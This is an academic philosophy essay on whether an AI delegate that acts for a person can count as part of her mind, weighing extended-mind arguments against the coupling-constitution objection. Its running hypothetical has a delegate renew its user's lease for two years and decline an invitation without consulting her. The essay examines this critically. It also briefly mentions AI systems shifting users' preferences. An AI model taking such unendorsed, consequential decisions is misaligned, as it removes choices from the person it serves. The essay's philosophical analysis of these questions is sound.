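# Is an AI delegate part of the person it acts for? The coupling-constitution objection and its bearing on agency

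## What it would mean for an AI delegate to be part of a person

An AI delegate is an AI system that decides and acts on behalf of a person, called its principal, and has lasting knowledge of that person. Some defenders of delegates hold that a principal who acts through a closely integrated delegate gives up none of her agency, because the delegate has become part of her. They draw on a dispute in the philosophy of mind, running since the late 1990s, over whether things outside the body, such as notebooks and calculators, can be parts of a human mind. The best-known objection to the view that they can is that it commits a coupling-constitution fallacy. Critics say that even the closest connection to a mind does not by itself make a thing part of that mind.

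### Ruth and her delegate

Suppose Ruth has used the same AI delegate for eight years. It has processed nearly everything she wrote, and it keeps a record of what she bought, whom she avoided and which plans she dropped. It drafts her letters in a style her friends cannot tell from her own. It runs her calendar, buys her groceries and train tickets, and negotiates with her landlord and insurer, often without asking her. Last month it turned down an invitation to speak at a conference because Ruth had resolved three years earlier to stop travelling in winter. It also renewed her lease for two years at a slightly lower rent, though she had never thought about how long her lease should be. She learned of both decisions from a weekly summary and changed nothing.

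Products on sale in late 2026 can do much of this in a weaker form. NPR's *AI agents can save you money* (2026) describes a retired man in Houston who asked Muse, an agent Meta launched in September, to clear out his old emails. It also found him a $50 saving he had not asked for. Google's *Introducing Gemini Spark* describes an agent that does subscribers' digital chores while they sleep, but is designed to ask before it spends money. MK (2026), in *Your AI agent will run your errands*, describes hobbyists who give their agents more freedom. They run the open-source agents OpenClaw and Hermes Agent on their own machines, connect them to their email, calendar and files, and largely leave them to work alone. A text file specifies what such an agent should value and what it must not do without asking.

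Zhao (2027), in *Gradual Cognitive Externalization*, describes an assistant that stores its user's decisions and preferences between sessions, and argues that systems like it can come to constitute part of their users' cognition. For this to happen, the person and the system must, among other things, adapt to each other for at least six months. Zhao grants that most files meant to capture a personality are still fixed descriptions that do not adapt. None of these products has worked for anyone for eight years, so that part of Ruth's case is invented.

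In a more distant future, every person might have a delegate far more capable than Ruth's. Each delegate would have accompanied its principal since her childhood, and would plan better than she does and predict her choices better than her family can. Delegates would settle most contracts, appointments and quarrels with one another, faster than any person could follow, and people would hear about the results. Nobody knows whether this will happen. But if it did, nearly everything that happened in a person's name would pass through a system outside her brain, and it would matter a great deal whether that system was part of her.

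### Causes and parts

Philosophers use the word constitution for the relation between a whole and what makes it up, as opposed to what merely affects it. Flour, water and salt constitute a loaf of bread. The oven's heat acts on these ingredients and is necessary for making the loaf, but it is not part of the loaf.

Coupling is a causal connection in which two things reliably influence each other. A rider and her horse are coupled because the horse turns when she shifts her weight and she tightens her grip when it stumbles, but neither is part of the other. Two dancers may respond to each other just as closely, and they are also both parts of a couple, which can win a prize that neither dancer could win alone. So when two things are tightly coupled, one may be part of the other, both may be parts of something larger, or they may just be two things that affect each other a lot.

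Ruth and her delegate are coupled, because her corrections change how it writes, and what it writes changes who answers her and what she does next. Whether the delegate is also part of Ruth is a separate question, and further evidence of coupling, such as more messages, faster replies or longer use, does not obviously settle it.

### Otto's notebook

In *The Extended Mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) give the argument that has persuaded many philosophers that an outside thing can be part of a mind. They begin with the computer game Tetris, in which a player must fit falling shapes into gaps. By the measurements they cite, rotating a shape 90 degrees with a button takes about 300 milliseconds, including the time to select the button, while rotating it in the imagination takes about 1,000. Players often press the button to find out whether a shape will fit, so pressing it looks like a way of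 thinking about the problem. Clark and Chalmers then imagine a brain implant that rotates shapes as fast as the button does. They expect us to count the implant's work as part of the player's thinking, and they ask what justifies treating the button differently. Its location outside the skull can't be the justification, because the dispute is over whether that location matters.

The example relies on a rule that philosophers now call the parity principle. Something in the world is part of the cognitive process if it does a job that we would readily call cognitive had it been done inside the head.

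Their second example concerns belief. Inga hears of an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, recalls that the museum is on 53rd Street, and walks there. She believed it was on 53rd Street even before she recalled the address. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and carries a notebook everywhere. He writes down what he learns and looks it up when he needs it. He too hears of the exhibition, finds the address in his notebook, and walks to 53rd Street. Clark and Chalmers hold that Otto, like Inga, believed the museum was there before he looked, because the notebook entry guides his actions in the same way that a stored memory guides hers. They add a Twin Otto, identical to Otto from the skin inward, who once wrote down 51st Street by mistake and so walks there instead. On this view, the two men have different beliefs although nothing inside their heads differs.

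Clark and Chalmers do not want every scrap of paper to count as a belief. They pick out four features of Otto's situation that make it a clear case:

1. The notebook is a constant in his life. When it holds something relevant, he seldom acts without looking.
2. He can get at the information directly and without trouble.
3. He accepts what he finds there automatically, as people usually accept their own memories.
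4. He consciously endorsed the information at some time in the past, and it is in the notebook because he did.

These are the trust-and-glue conditions. Clark and Chalmers have doubts about the last one, since a person might acquire a belief through subliminal perception, or through tampering with her memory, without endorsing it. The endorsement condition matters for a delegate. Ruth once resolved to stay at home in winter, but she never endorsed a two-year lease. Clark and Chalmers regard the other three conditions as playing a crucial role, though they do not offer the list as a strict definition. As a case loses these features, the word "belief" fits it less well, and in intermediate cases there may be no fact of the matter about whether the person has the belief. A person who sometimes consults her diary and sometimes answers "I don't know" is an intermediate case.

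### Extended or embedded

Extended cognition is the hypothesis that some human cognitive processes have parts outside the body. If Clark and Chalmers are right, Otto's notebook is such a part. On the rival hypothesis, embedded cognition, such props remain outside the mind that uses them. Rupert (2004), in *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition*, defines embedded cognition as the view that cognitive processes depend very heavily, and in previously unexpected ways, on props and devices outside the organism and on the structure of its surroundings.

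Rupert describes a man who wants to speak to his best friend, the only other person in the room. He could keep a detailed mental picture of the whole room and search it for something that matches his stored image of her. Or he could glance around for signs of life, which takes far less mental effort but works only because anything alive and easily visible in this room will be the friend. A psychologist who ignored the room would credit the man with mental processes he does not have. The psychologist can avoid this mistake without treating the room as part of the man's mind.

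Under both hypotheses, therefore, Otto depends so heavily on his notebook that he will be lost without it, and Ruth will struggle if her delegate vanishes overnight. If the notebook is gone, the extended view is that Otto has lost some of his beliefs, whereas the embedded view is that he has lost something he relied on, as a carpenter might lose his tools. Rupert prefers the embedded view, arguing that dependence explains the same facts more simply.

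We may need to study a person's surroundings to understand how she thinks, but that does not make them part of her thinking. Rupert gives a historical comparison. Nobody can fully understand the German invasion of Poland without knowing about the German economy of the 1920s, yet that economy is not part of the invasion. Likewise, a biographer of Ruth would have to study her delegate closely whether or not it was part of her.

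The two camps also agree that a person's thinking could extend into an external device. Chalmers, in *Extended Cognition and Extended Consciousness*, returns to Clark's case of Diva, a woman who loses the ability to do division after slight brain damage and regains it when an external silicon circuit linked to her brain takes over the task. Adams, Aizawa and Rupert, the leading critics of extended cognition, all accept that her thinking could extend into the circuit. Chalmers therefore takes the dispute to be about things that a person reaches by perceiving and acting. He now restates the thesis as the claim that outside things can partly constitute a person's cognitive processes and mental states in virtue of her perceiving them and acting on them. Otto reads and writes in his notebook, and Ruth reads her delegate's summaries and types corrections, so both cases fall within the dispute.

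### Process, mind, self and agency

Otto's case concerns a belief, but the defence of delegates concerns a person's agency. Getting from one to the other involves four separate claims: that a process is extended, that a mind is, that a self is, and that agency is.

A thinking process is extended if part of it happens outside the body, as when someone does long multiplication on paper or rotates a shape on a screen. Clark and Chalmers concede that one could accept everything they say about Tetris and still hold that beliefs, desires and experiences all depend on the brain alone, so they needed the Otto case to argue that the mind is extended too. Gertler divides their argument into these two parts and finds the one about beliefs more contentious. Chalmers says it is not obvious that extended processes imply extended mental states, or the reverse. Clark and Chalmers's claim about the mind covers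 beliefs like Otto's, but they allow in the original article that experiences may depend only on what is inside the body.

Clark and Chalmers say that an extended mind seems to imply an extended self, because a person's standing beliefs help make her who she is. If some of Otto's beliefs are in his notebook, then Otto himself is a system made up of an organism and outside resources. They think that to deny this consistently, one would have to limit the self to whatever is passing through consciousness at the moment. But one could accept that the mind is extended and deny that Otto is. On this view, the belief about 53rd Street belongs to a larger system, Otto together with his notebook, and Otto the man is only one part of it.

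Agency here means the capacity to form, hold and revise aims and to bring about actions because of them. Clark and Chalmers write that agents are spread into the world, but their examples concern remembering and problem-solving, and they do not work out what this implies about who made a decision or who is responsible for it. Clark seems to have felt the difficulty, since Rupert reports in a footnote that Clark sometimes resists the extended view of the self, partly because of a concern about agency and moral responsibility.

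Delegates make the difference between memory and agency harder to ignore. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, divide agency into seven capacities that a system can have to different degrees: representing its surroundings, pursuing goals, forming expectations about the value of possible actions, deciding, planning, learning from the results, and doing all this more or less without outside control. A robot vacuum cleaner that maps a room has several of these to a small degree. Current AI agents have considerably more, although humans still set most of their final goals and leave them to work out the steps. Otto's notebook has none of these capacities; it supplies an address, and Otto decides what to do. Ruth's delegate weighed a lower rent against a longer commitment and chose while Ruth was thinking about something else. Chai and Railton also note that a system made up of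 agents, such as an organised group, can itself be an agent, which would be one way to describe Ruth and her delegate together.

The agency-preservation claim is that a person who acts through a delegate keeps their agency. For Ruth, the argument from parthood would start from the premise that she and her delegate are so closely integrated that it has become part of her. The second step is that she decides whatever a part of her decides in the ordinary course of things. The new lease would then be her own doing, just as if she had renewed it out of habit. Adams and Aizawa's objection that being coupled is not being a part applies to the first step. Clark's hesitation applies to the second, because something might be part of Ruth's mind without her having made its decisions.

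If the delegate is not part of Ruth, it may be a resource she uses, like a map, or a second agent, like a lawyer with authority to sign for her. Either way, something other than Ruth chose the two-year term, and a defender has to explain in some other way how she kept her agency. There probably is such an explanation, since people who act through lawyers do not usually feel that they have stopped running their own lives. It is also unclear whether being part of Ruth would be enough for her to keep her agency. A compulsion is part of the person who has it, yet people with compulsions often say that the compulsion controls them.

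## The case that a delegate can become part of its principal

Philosophers who think that a mind can extend beyond the body mostly argue in one of two ways. Some appeal to what an outside thing does for a person, and others to how it combines with what her brain does. They developed both arguments around notebooks and pencils, but the arguments look stronger for Ruth's delegate, which does far more of what a mind does than any notebook.

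### The argument from function

Functionalism is the view that what makes something a mental state is what it does, whatever it consists of. Pain, for instance, is whatever state tends to result from injury and tends to cause wincing, distress and a wish for it to stop. A Martian without a single neuron could be in pain if it had a state with those causes and effects. Clark and Chalmers's parity principle fits naturally with this view. With Ruth's delegate added, the argument runs as follows:

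1. What makes a state or process mental is the job it does in the system it belongs to.
2. Where a thing is makes no difference to whether it does that job.
3. So if something outside a person's body does the job of a mental state or process in her thinking, it is part of her mind.
4. Ruth's delegate does such jobs. It remembers her resolutions, compares options and settles on one.
5. So Ruth's delegate is part of her mind.

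Wheeler's *In Defense of Extended Functionalism* (2010) gives a precise version of steps 1 to 3. Functionalists traditionally define a mental state by its causal relations to sensory inputs, behavioural outputs and other mental states. Wheeler points out that this wording may place the boundary of the mind at the skin, since inputs can be read as what reaches the eyes and ears, and outputs as what the muscles do. He therefore defines a mental state by its causal relations to the inputs, outputs and other states of a system, and leaves open where the system ends. He follows Clark in calling this position extended functionalism. It implies only that a mind could extend beyond the skin, not that anyone's does.

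Adams and Aizawa accept that something other than neurons could in principle do cognitive work, but they conjecture that nothing else does, because a process as distinctive as thinking should have an equally distinctive mechanism. Wheeler replies with an example from biochemistry. Vertebrates and fruit flies both have enzymes that break down alcohol, but the two kinds have no similarity in sequence, differ in structure and use different chemical reactions. So one distinctive process can have two quite different mechanisms. The example refutes the general rule that Adams and Aizawa rely on, but it gives no positive reason to think that anyone remembers things with anything but neurons.

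A harder problem is how closely an outside resource has to match the brain. People remember pairs of words better when they make up the link between them, and a notebook in which someone else wrote the links would give its user no such advantage. Rupert takes differences like this to show that notebooks and memories are different kinds of thing. Wheeler asks us to imagine a woman whose brain stores and retrieves information well but lacks this advantage. Psychologists would want to study her, but none would conclude that she had no memory. So memory doesn't require the advantage, and Otto's notebook isn't ruled out for lacking it.

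That seems right, but the reply depends on a loose description of memory, and looser descriptions fit more things. Wheeler discusses an example from Mark Sprevak in which a man has a program on his computer that can calculate dates in the Mayan calendar 5,000 years ahead, but never runs it. If a Martian had the same unused program in its head, we would probably count it as part of the Martian's mind. By parity, the program on the computer would then be part of the man's mind, which is hard to believe. Wheeler answers that being inside a head, even a Martian's, does not make a program cognitive. On his reading, parity means that inner and outer things must meet the same standard, which is set independently of both.

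Wheeler admits that this requires an account of the standard, and he and Clark disagree about where to find one. Clark would go by people's ordinary judgments of what counts as cognitive. Wheeler thinks those judgments are biased towards inner processes and wants a scientific theory instead. Without a standard, step 4 is hard to assess. Ruth's delegate could presumably draft a will under Portuguese law, though she has never asked it to, and functionalism alone does not settle whether she now has that ability.

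Writing in 2010, Wheeler also imagines owning a mobile device that runs neural-network software, which is probably about as close to an AI delegate as a writer would have come at the time. If the device were part of his cognitive system, he says, some of the fine detail of how his mind works would lie outside his skin. But he assumes for the sake of argument that the device is part of that system, and does not try to show it.

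The argument also has a gap between steps 3 and 4. Ruth's sister may remember a good deal about Ruth, but those memories function as part of the sister's thinking. The defender has to show that the delegate remembers and chooses as part of Ruth's system, rather than as a separate system working for her.

### The argument from complementarity

Paper lets someone multiplying two large numbers break one difficult problem into many easy ones and store the intermediate results. Her brain supplies the multiplication tables and keeps track of which step comes next. She needs the paper because nothing in her head works like it. On Wheeler's description of the extended view, brain, hand and paper form a single cognitive system. Its elements make different contributions, and each of them counts as cognitive.

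Wheeler notes that some philosophers, including Richard Menary and John Sutton, defend extended cognition without the parity principle. On the complementarity view associated with them, an outside part must combine with what the brain does into one process, but it need not resemble anything in the brain. The combination is often useful because the two differ. Rupert's point about word pairs is a much weaker objection to this view, which does not depend on a notebook behaving like a memory.

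This argument suits AI systems well, since a language model has been trained on more text than any person could read and works very differently from a brain. Suppose Ruth has to write to her brother after a quarrel. She types a few angry lines and the delegate offers a calmer version. She strikes out a sentence that sounds false and, reading the rest, realises that she is more hurt than angry. She tells the delegate so, and it rewrites the opening. After six rounds of this, it may be impossible to say whether the last paragraph came from Ruth or the delegate, and the whole exchange can seem like one piece of thinking.

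With the lease, by contrast, Ruth contributed only eight years of records and a standing permission to act, and the delegate did the rest alone. Rivera-Novoa and Duarte Arias (2025), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Extended Cognition in Science Learning Contexts*, use the extended view to examine AI's effects on students and warn that it is likely to replace some of their thinking. A delegate that handles a matter from start to finish replaces its principal's thinking in the same way. So the argument from complementarity is strongest when Ruth does much of the work herself, but defenders of delegates need it most for decisions like the lease, where she did none.

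Those who think the delegate is part of Ruth could answer that the relevant process is the whole eight years, including all her corrections, and that the lease was one step in it. Ruth didn't attend to that step, just as a driver doesn't attend to every turn of the wheel. But if a process can be that long and loose, Ruth's marriage probably qualifies too, and few people would say her husband is part of her mind because they have corrected each other for years.

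### Claims about generative AI

Clark (2025) himself applies the idea of the extended mind to AI in *Extending Minds with Generative AI*. He holds that humans are by nature builders of hybrid thinking systems, which fluidly incorporate non-biological resources, and that recognising this should change how we see both the dangers and the promise of AI. If he is right about human nature, it would be unsurprising for some AI system to become part of someone's thinking. It does not follow that a system which bargains with landlords is among the resources a person has incorporated.

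In *ChatGPT, extended*, Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025) ask whether a language model, rather than its user, can be an extended system. They built a system called Digital Andy, which answers questions about Clark's philosophy using a database of 58 of his publications, nearly a million words in all. When a user types a question, an app searches the database for relevant passages and sends them to the model along with the question. The model's reliance on the database looks a lot like Otto's reliance on his notebook.

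They found that the model, when told to impersonate Clark, could answer some of the questions reasonably well without the database, presumably because its training data included his work. To see whether this matters, they imagine that Inga remembers the museum's address but decides to use a notebook anyway. They conclude that her remembering the address would not stop the notebook from being part of her mind, as long as she actually used what was written in it. By the same reasoning, Ruth's delegate could be where her resolution about winter travel is stored, even if she could have recalled it herself.

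But their verdict on Digital Andy is negative, for a reason that matters for delegates. Otto opens his notebook because he wants to see an exhibition, but the model in Digital Andy never starts a search. The app starts the search, passes the results to the model and collects the answer, so one could just as well call the model a part of the app. Smart and his colleagues call this the agency problem. They add in a footnote that they do not all agree on its importance and that the view in the paper is the lead author's. They also expect the problem to disappear for newer models that start their own searches.

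They then consider a man called George who looks things up for Otto. If George does this when Otto asks, or watches Otto closely enough to anticipate what he will need to know, they think Otto might still count as believing what George would find. George would be part of the network that underlies Otto's beliefs. This supports the case for delegates, because anticipating what Ruth needs is a large part of what her delegate does. However, George only supplies information, and Otto then acts on it. The lease renewal began when the delegate noticed a date and ended when the landlord received a contract, and Ruth was involved in neither step. If it matters who starts a process and whom it affects, one could instead describe Ruth as one of the delegate's resources, since the delegate looked up her past choices.

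Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026), in *Position*, go further. In a proposal they call "AI as Part of Self", they argue that we should model AI as a functional component of an individual's own cognition rather than as a tool or a social partner. Their main concern is safety. They think that once a system shapes what a person notices and which options she considers, constraining it from outside will not keep it safe, and designers should work on how the person and the system regulate each other.

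We can model something as a part without claiming that it is one, just as an economist may model a household as a single person without believing that it is one. Gutoreva and her colleagues also describe the human and the AI as a coupled unit in which each constrains the other, which sounds more like the two dancers than like one person with an extra part. They suggest measuring how closely the two are linked by how much can be learned about one's decisions from the other's. Nobody doubts that Ruth and her delegate are coupled, and a high score would only confirm it.

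In the arrangement they favour, humans remain responsible for setting goals and making value judgments, while AI contributes abilities such as pattern recognition and rapid inference. Weighing the freedom to move house against a slightly lower rent is a value judgment, so under this arrangement it was Ruth's to make. They warn against delegation without such boundaries. They also concede that nobody has directly validated their framework, and that claims based mainly on chatbots may not apply to agents that work over long periods, as Ruth's delegate does.

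Noller (2025), in *4E cognition and the coevolution of human–AI interaction*, applies the idea to agency. He holds that language models help to constitute human agency and are neither something like persons nor mere instruments. But he is describing how the models enter into practices that many people share, which leaves open whether a particular system is part of a particular person. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2024), in *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, propose a new category, "midtended" cognition, for what people and generative AI produce together. It lies between creation that a person intends and directs from within and processes that extend beyond her. Ruth's letter to her brother might belong in this category, but the lease probably would not, because she did not direct it at all.

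### The four conditions applied to Ruth

Clark denies that a connection to a mind is enough to make an object cognitive, so much depends on what else he requires. Clark and Chalmers wrote their trust-and-glue conditions for stored beliefs, but Ruth's delegate makes decisions as well as storing information. Two of its decisions, to decline a conference invitation and to renew a lease, are useful tests of the conditions.

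The delegate easily meets the condition of being a constant in its user's life, since Ruth books almost nothing without it. But Otto consults his notebook and then acts, whereas the delegate often acts without Ruth consulting it. For example, it renewed her lease without her doing anything.

Access is usually easy too. Ruth can ask what her insurer offered in March and have the answer in seconds, and she could have retrieved her winter resolution just as quickly. But she couldn't have looked up how long her lease should be until the delegate worked out that two years was best, because before then no opinion about it existed in her head or in the delegate's records.

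Automatic acceptance is less clear. In Clark's later wording, which Oliveira (2025), in *Rethinking Human-AI interactions through the maintainability*, quotes, a person should endorse what the resource delivers more or less automatically and trust it about as much as a clear memory. Ruth read the weekly summary and changed nothing, which looks like a pass. But what she accepted without question was the news that her lease now ran for two years. She would have believed her bank just as readily if it had told her that her rent had gone up. Believing the report is different from agreeing that two years was the right length, and we don't know whether she gave that any thought. Her acceptance also came too late to guide anything. Otto walks to 53rd Street because he accepts what his notebook says, while Ruth's landlord had his contract before she read a word. (If she had checked every decision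 carefully in advance, she would have had more control and would have failed this condition outright.)

The remaining condition is past endorsement, which the refused invitation meets and the lease does not. The delegate had to apply Ruth's general resolution about winter to a particular conference, but Otto also has to work out which way to walk from the address in his notebook.

A defender might drop this condition, as Clark does when he lists only the other three. It would then not matter that Ruth had never thought about the lease's length. But anything the delegate reliably had on hand, and that Ruth would accept without thinking, could also count as something she already believed, including things the company behind the delegate would like her to believe. Noller reports Haraldsen's argument that many digital systems serve corporate interests that diverge from those of their users, and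 that people let the corporate interests into their thinking along with the technology.

The delegate's record of what Ruth has decided and endorsed meets these conditions about as well as Otto's notebook does, but the conclusions the delegate reaches by itself meet them much less well. Someone persuaded by Clark and Chalmers could accept that the record is part of Ruth's memory and still deny that whatever negotiated with her landlord is part of her.

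### Conclusions nobody considered

Defenders have a good reply. Brains reach unconsidered conclusions all the time. Ruth may view a flat, dislike it at once and realize only weeks later that the low ceilings had put her off. She never decided how much ceilings should matter, but some process in her head weighed them, and we call the result her judgment. If she never has to endorse the weights her brain uses, it seems unfair to demand that she endorse the delegate's. Functionalists can add that choosing between a lower rent and a longer commitment is plainly a cognitive process when it happens in a head.

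The reply shows that failing the endorsement condition does not rule out a delegate's being part of its principal. But functionalists define a mental state partly by its relations to other mental states, and in this respect Ruth's dislike of the flat differs from the delegate's preference for a two-year lease. Ruth felt her dislike, and it changed what she said to the agent and which flats she viewed next. It could also have been outweighed by something else she wanted, such as a garden. The delegate's preference drew on her records and led to a contract, but it did not interact with her current hopes or worries. If she had been wondering that week whether to move in with someone, the thought would have made no difference unless she had typed it somewhere.

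This is a matter of degree, and a future delegate could do much better. Suppose it took account of Ruth's passing moods and half-formed plans, and its tentative conclusions reached her early enough for her to feel drawn to them or put off. Its preferences would then have many of the connections that her own unconscious preferences have. The functionalist case for calling it part of her would be considerably stronger than it is for her current delegate, even if she still never thought about the length of her lease.

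Other philosophers would rather add a condition, since the original ones were meant for a notebook, which changes only when somebody writes in it. Zhao's requirement that person and system adapt to each other for months is one example. Oliveira adds a condition he calls maintainability. He argues that meeting the conditions at the start is not enough, because an AI system can later change its user's preferences or start to pursue its own interpretation of what she wants. The user must therefore keep evaluating whether the AI is still reliable, trustworthy and accessible. If it is not, she must expel it, and the extended system ends. Oliveira also wants the AI to remain subordinate to the human and to have an off switch from the beginning.

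Ruth's weekly summary might count as a weak form of this evaluation, although a person who has changed nothing for months may have stopped evaluating. But maintainability is an odd test of parthood, because a person's hippocampus, a part of the brain that memory depends on, is part of her even though she doesn't continually assess it with the option of removing it if it works badly. Being able to review and dismiss something is more typical of our relations with employees. Maintainability makes better sense as advice about which systems are safe to let into one's thinking. Oliveira gives advice of that kind when he recommends that people not couple their minds with AI systems until they understand those systems better.

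## Adams and Aizawa: being coupled is not being a part

Ruth and her delegate have shaped each other for eight years, and most arguments for counting the delegate as part of her rely on that closeness. Adams and Aizawa reply in *Defending the Bounds of Cognition* that closeness is the wrong kind of evidence. They open by asking, as a joke, why the pencil thought that 2 + 2 = 4. Clark's answer, they suggest, would be "Because it was coupled to the mathematician."

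### The pencil, the nerve and the thermostat

Some philosophers infer that an object is part of a person's cognitive apparatus because it is coupled to her. Adams and Aizawa call this the coupling-constitution fallacy and consider it the most common mistake that defenders of the extended mind make. They don't think the inference is rescued by adding that the person uses the object constantly and trusts it. By Clark's reasoning, they say, a rock would become part of someone's memory if she carried it everywhere, used it a lot and trusted it implicitly. This is a little unfair to Clark, because his conditions concern information that a person can retrieve, and a rock provides little.

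Their example from the body is better. When a motor nerve releases its chemical signal, the muscle it ends at contracts. The nerve and the muscle are very closely coupled, but the nerve is not part of the muscle, and the release of the signal is not part of the contraction.

In that example, most of the influence runs one way. In *Why the Mind Is Still in the Head*, Adams and Aizawa add an example in which influence runs both ways, as it does between Ruth and her delegate. A metal strip in a thermostat bends as the room warms or cools. This switches the air conditioner on and off, which changes the room's temperature and bends the strip again. Nobody would say that the bending extends into the room.

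They make the same point about people. A dinner guest who asks for the salt causes her neighbour to intend to pass it. The neighbour would not have had that intention without the guest, yet everything that makes up the intention may be in the neighbour's head. Similarly, a line in the weekly summary may cause Ruth to decide to ring her brother. The delegate has then helped cause her decision, but that doesn't make the delegate part of the decision.

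Coupling is therefore not enough to make something part of a person. A notebook or delegate could still be part of someone, because a bad argument can have a true conclusion.

### Systems and the processes inside them

Defenders of extended cognition often argue that a person and her tools form a single cognitive system, and conclude that cognition extends into the tools. Adams and Aizawa are willing to grant that there is such a system, but they reject the conclusion. In an air-conditioning system, the cooling of air as it passes over the coil is perhaps air conditioning, but the flow of electricity in the thermostat surely isn't. In a sound system, the speakers produce sound but the volume control does not. So Ruth and her delegate could form a cognitive system without any thinking going on in the delegate.

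In *A review of Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa, The Bounds of Cognition*, Shapiro (2009) counts the distinction between being coupled to a system and being part of it among the most important contributions of their 2008 book. He gives the example of a shovel, which may be indispensable for digging a hole but does not extend the digger's muscles. However, he doubts that many people hold the stronger view that thinking takes place inside pens and notebooks. He would say that what happens in a particular vein is part of the overall process of circulation, and a defender of extended cognition could likewise say that what happens in a notebook is part of the overall process of thinking. Aizawa replies to doubts of this kind in *The coupling-constitution fallacy revisited* (2010), arguing that people widely recognise the simplest coupling arguments as fallacious but still underestimate how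 often they turn up.

The distinction creates a problem for defenders of delegates but not for defenders of notebooks. We naturally say that the air-conditioning system cooled the room, although only the coil did any cooling. Similarly, one might say that the system made up of Ruth and her delegate chose a two-year lease, although only the delegate did any choosing. But Ruth is one component of that system, so calling the choice hers on these grounds is like saying that the thermostat cooled the room.

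### What Adams and Aizawa think cognition is

According to Adams and Aizawa, a thing is part of someone's thinking because of its own nature, not because it is coupled to her. They conclude that we need a mark of the cognitive, meaning whatever distinguishes cognitive processes from all others. They admit that psychology has no well-established theory of this, but they propose two conditions.

One condition Adams and Aizawa place on cognitive processes is that they involve non-derived content. The content of a sign or a thought is what it is about. A white flag means surrender and the word "dog" means dogs by convention, so their content is derived. A thought about a tree is about trees without any such convention. Adams and Aizawa suppose that it has this content because it satisfies some natural condition, perhaps a certain causal relation to trees. They allow that a cognitive process may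 include elements without content, such as a mental equivalent of punctuation, but hold that a process with no non-derived content is not cognitive. They apply this to Clark and Chalmers's Tetris example, where they say the shapes on the screen are the blocks and so do not represent them.

Clark had objected that some thinking uses conventional signs. For example, people can reason about sets by picturing two overlapping circles, where by convention the overlap stands for what the sets have in common. Adams and Aizawa answer that the convention settles what circles on paper mean, and that the mental picture depends on the convention only historically, just as nobody could have pictured a car before there were cars. They add that people can agree on what a flag means because they can point to it, whereas nobody can yet pick out a pattern of firing neurons and arrange for it to mean something.

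Aizawa (2010), in *The Boundaries Still Stand*, answers a related worry from Justin Fisher that memories seem to get their content from perceptions, which would make that content derived. Aizawa says that "derived" here means conventional, and perception does not set up a convention for memory to follow. He imagines a machine that adds one to any number. Its builder stipulates that four strokes stand for four, and the machine adds a stroke to make five. The machine derives the answer by working it out, but the strokes' content is derived in Aizawa's sense because the builder stipulated it.

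The other condition is that cognitive processes work by distinctive causal principles. For example, people remember the first and last items of a list better than those in the middle, while a hard drive stores every item equally well. Under Weber's law, the smallest difference a person can notice between two weights grows in proportion to the weights. Adams and Aizawa think such regularities hold for processes in the brain but not for any that extend from the brain into a tool.

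In *The bounds of cognition*, Adams and Aizawa (2001) present all of this as a claim about how things happen to be, and call their view contingent intracranialism. They accept that cognition outside the body is logically possible, and perhaps compatible with the laws of nature, but say that nobody has shown that it now exists. They later imagine a person whose retina contains artificial cells that respond to light exactly as natural ones do. If perception is cognitive and begins at the retina, some of her cognition would take place in manufactured parts. So they cannot rule out Ruth's delegate just because it runs in a data centre or because a company built it, and have to look at what goes on inside it.

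### Clark's reply

In *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind*, Clark answers Adams and Aizawa's joke about a thinking pencil with one about a neuron in V4, a brain region that processes vision. He asks why the neuron thought it was seeing a spiral, and answers that it was coupled to the monkey. It is absurd to suppose that a single neuron thinks, but nobody concludes from this that the neuron is not part of the monkey's visual system. Likewise, the absurdity of a thinking pencil does not show that a pencil cannot be part of a system that thinks.

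Clark says he meant coupling to explain how an object that is neither cognitive nor noncognitive by itself becomes part of a cognitive system. He says he never meant it to make the object itself cognitive, and finds it hard to see what that would mean. He also doesn't think that every kind of coupling is enough, which is why he and Chalmers spent most of their article on the conditions of trust and easy access. He adds that they never claimed such extension was common, only that it would occur in circumstances that are easy to imagine and need no great leap in technology.

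Clark then argues that Adams and Aizawa need coupling as well. Even if some things are fit by nature to be parts of a cognitive process, something must still determine whether such a thing belongs to this system, another one or none. Two monkeys may have V4 neurons of exactly the same kind, and a neuron presumably belongs to one monkey because of how it is connected to the rest of that monkey. Clark cannot see what else could determine this.

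Clark grants that a thinking system may need some states with non-derived content, but not that every part of it does. When Otto reads his notebook, his brain has plenty of non-derived content. Clark imagines Martians who can store images of pages of text in their heads and read them later. He thinks we would count the stored images as part of their memory, even though the text gets its meaning from convention, just as the text in Otto's notebook does.

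The neuron example shows that a part of a thinker need not think, so the joke about the pencil fails. But we already knew that the neuron was part of the monkey, and the dispute is over whether the pencil is part of the mathematician. Here Clark relies on his account of the right kind of coupling, so the charge of fallacy depends on whether that account is correct.

### Special kinds of coupling

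Some defenders think the charge fails for a simpler reason. Piredda (2017), in *The Mark of the Cognitive and the Coupling-Constitution Fallacy*, quotes Kagan and Lassiter's (2013) point that even if coupling and constitution are different relations, one may still guarantee the other. Being a renate (an animal with kidneys) is a different property from being a chordate (a member of the group that includes all vertebrates), but it could be a law of nature that every renate is a chordate.

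The logic is right, but the nerve and the thermostat show that there is no such law for coupling in general, so a defender needs a law for some special kind of coupling. Piredda agrees and says defenders should embrace the inference. She argues that, given some minimal idea of what cognition is, coupling is the best guide to where a cognitive system ends, and that it looks like a poor guide only to people who already assume the system ends at the skin. To avoid counting too much as cognitive, she requires that the coupling be reliable. Following Clark, she also requires that the person produce something, such as a gesture or a written sentence, that feeds back into the person's thinking and drives it forward.

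Ruth's letter to her brother fits this description well, because what she wrote kept coming back to her and changing what she thought. The lease does not fit, because the delegate took in eight years of her messages and purchases and produced a contract with her landlord, not something that fed back into her thinking.

In *Cognitive Spread*, Zed Adams and Maher object that the charge of fallacy misdescribes what defenders say. On their account, defenders infer that Otto and the notebook together make up a third thing, not that the notebook is part of Otto because it is coupled to him. They take the idea from John Haugeland, who finds his way from Berkeley to San Jose by staying on the right road and concludes that he and the road form one cognitive system. They say Fred Adams and Aizawa wrongly assume that because Haugeland is sometimes a complete cognitive system by himself, he always is.

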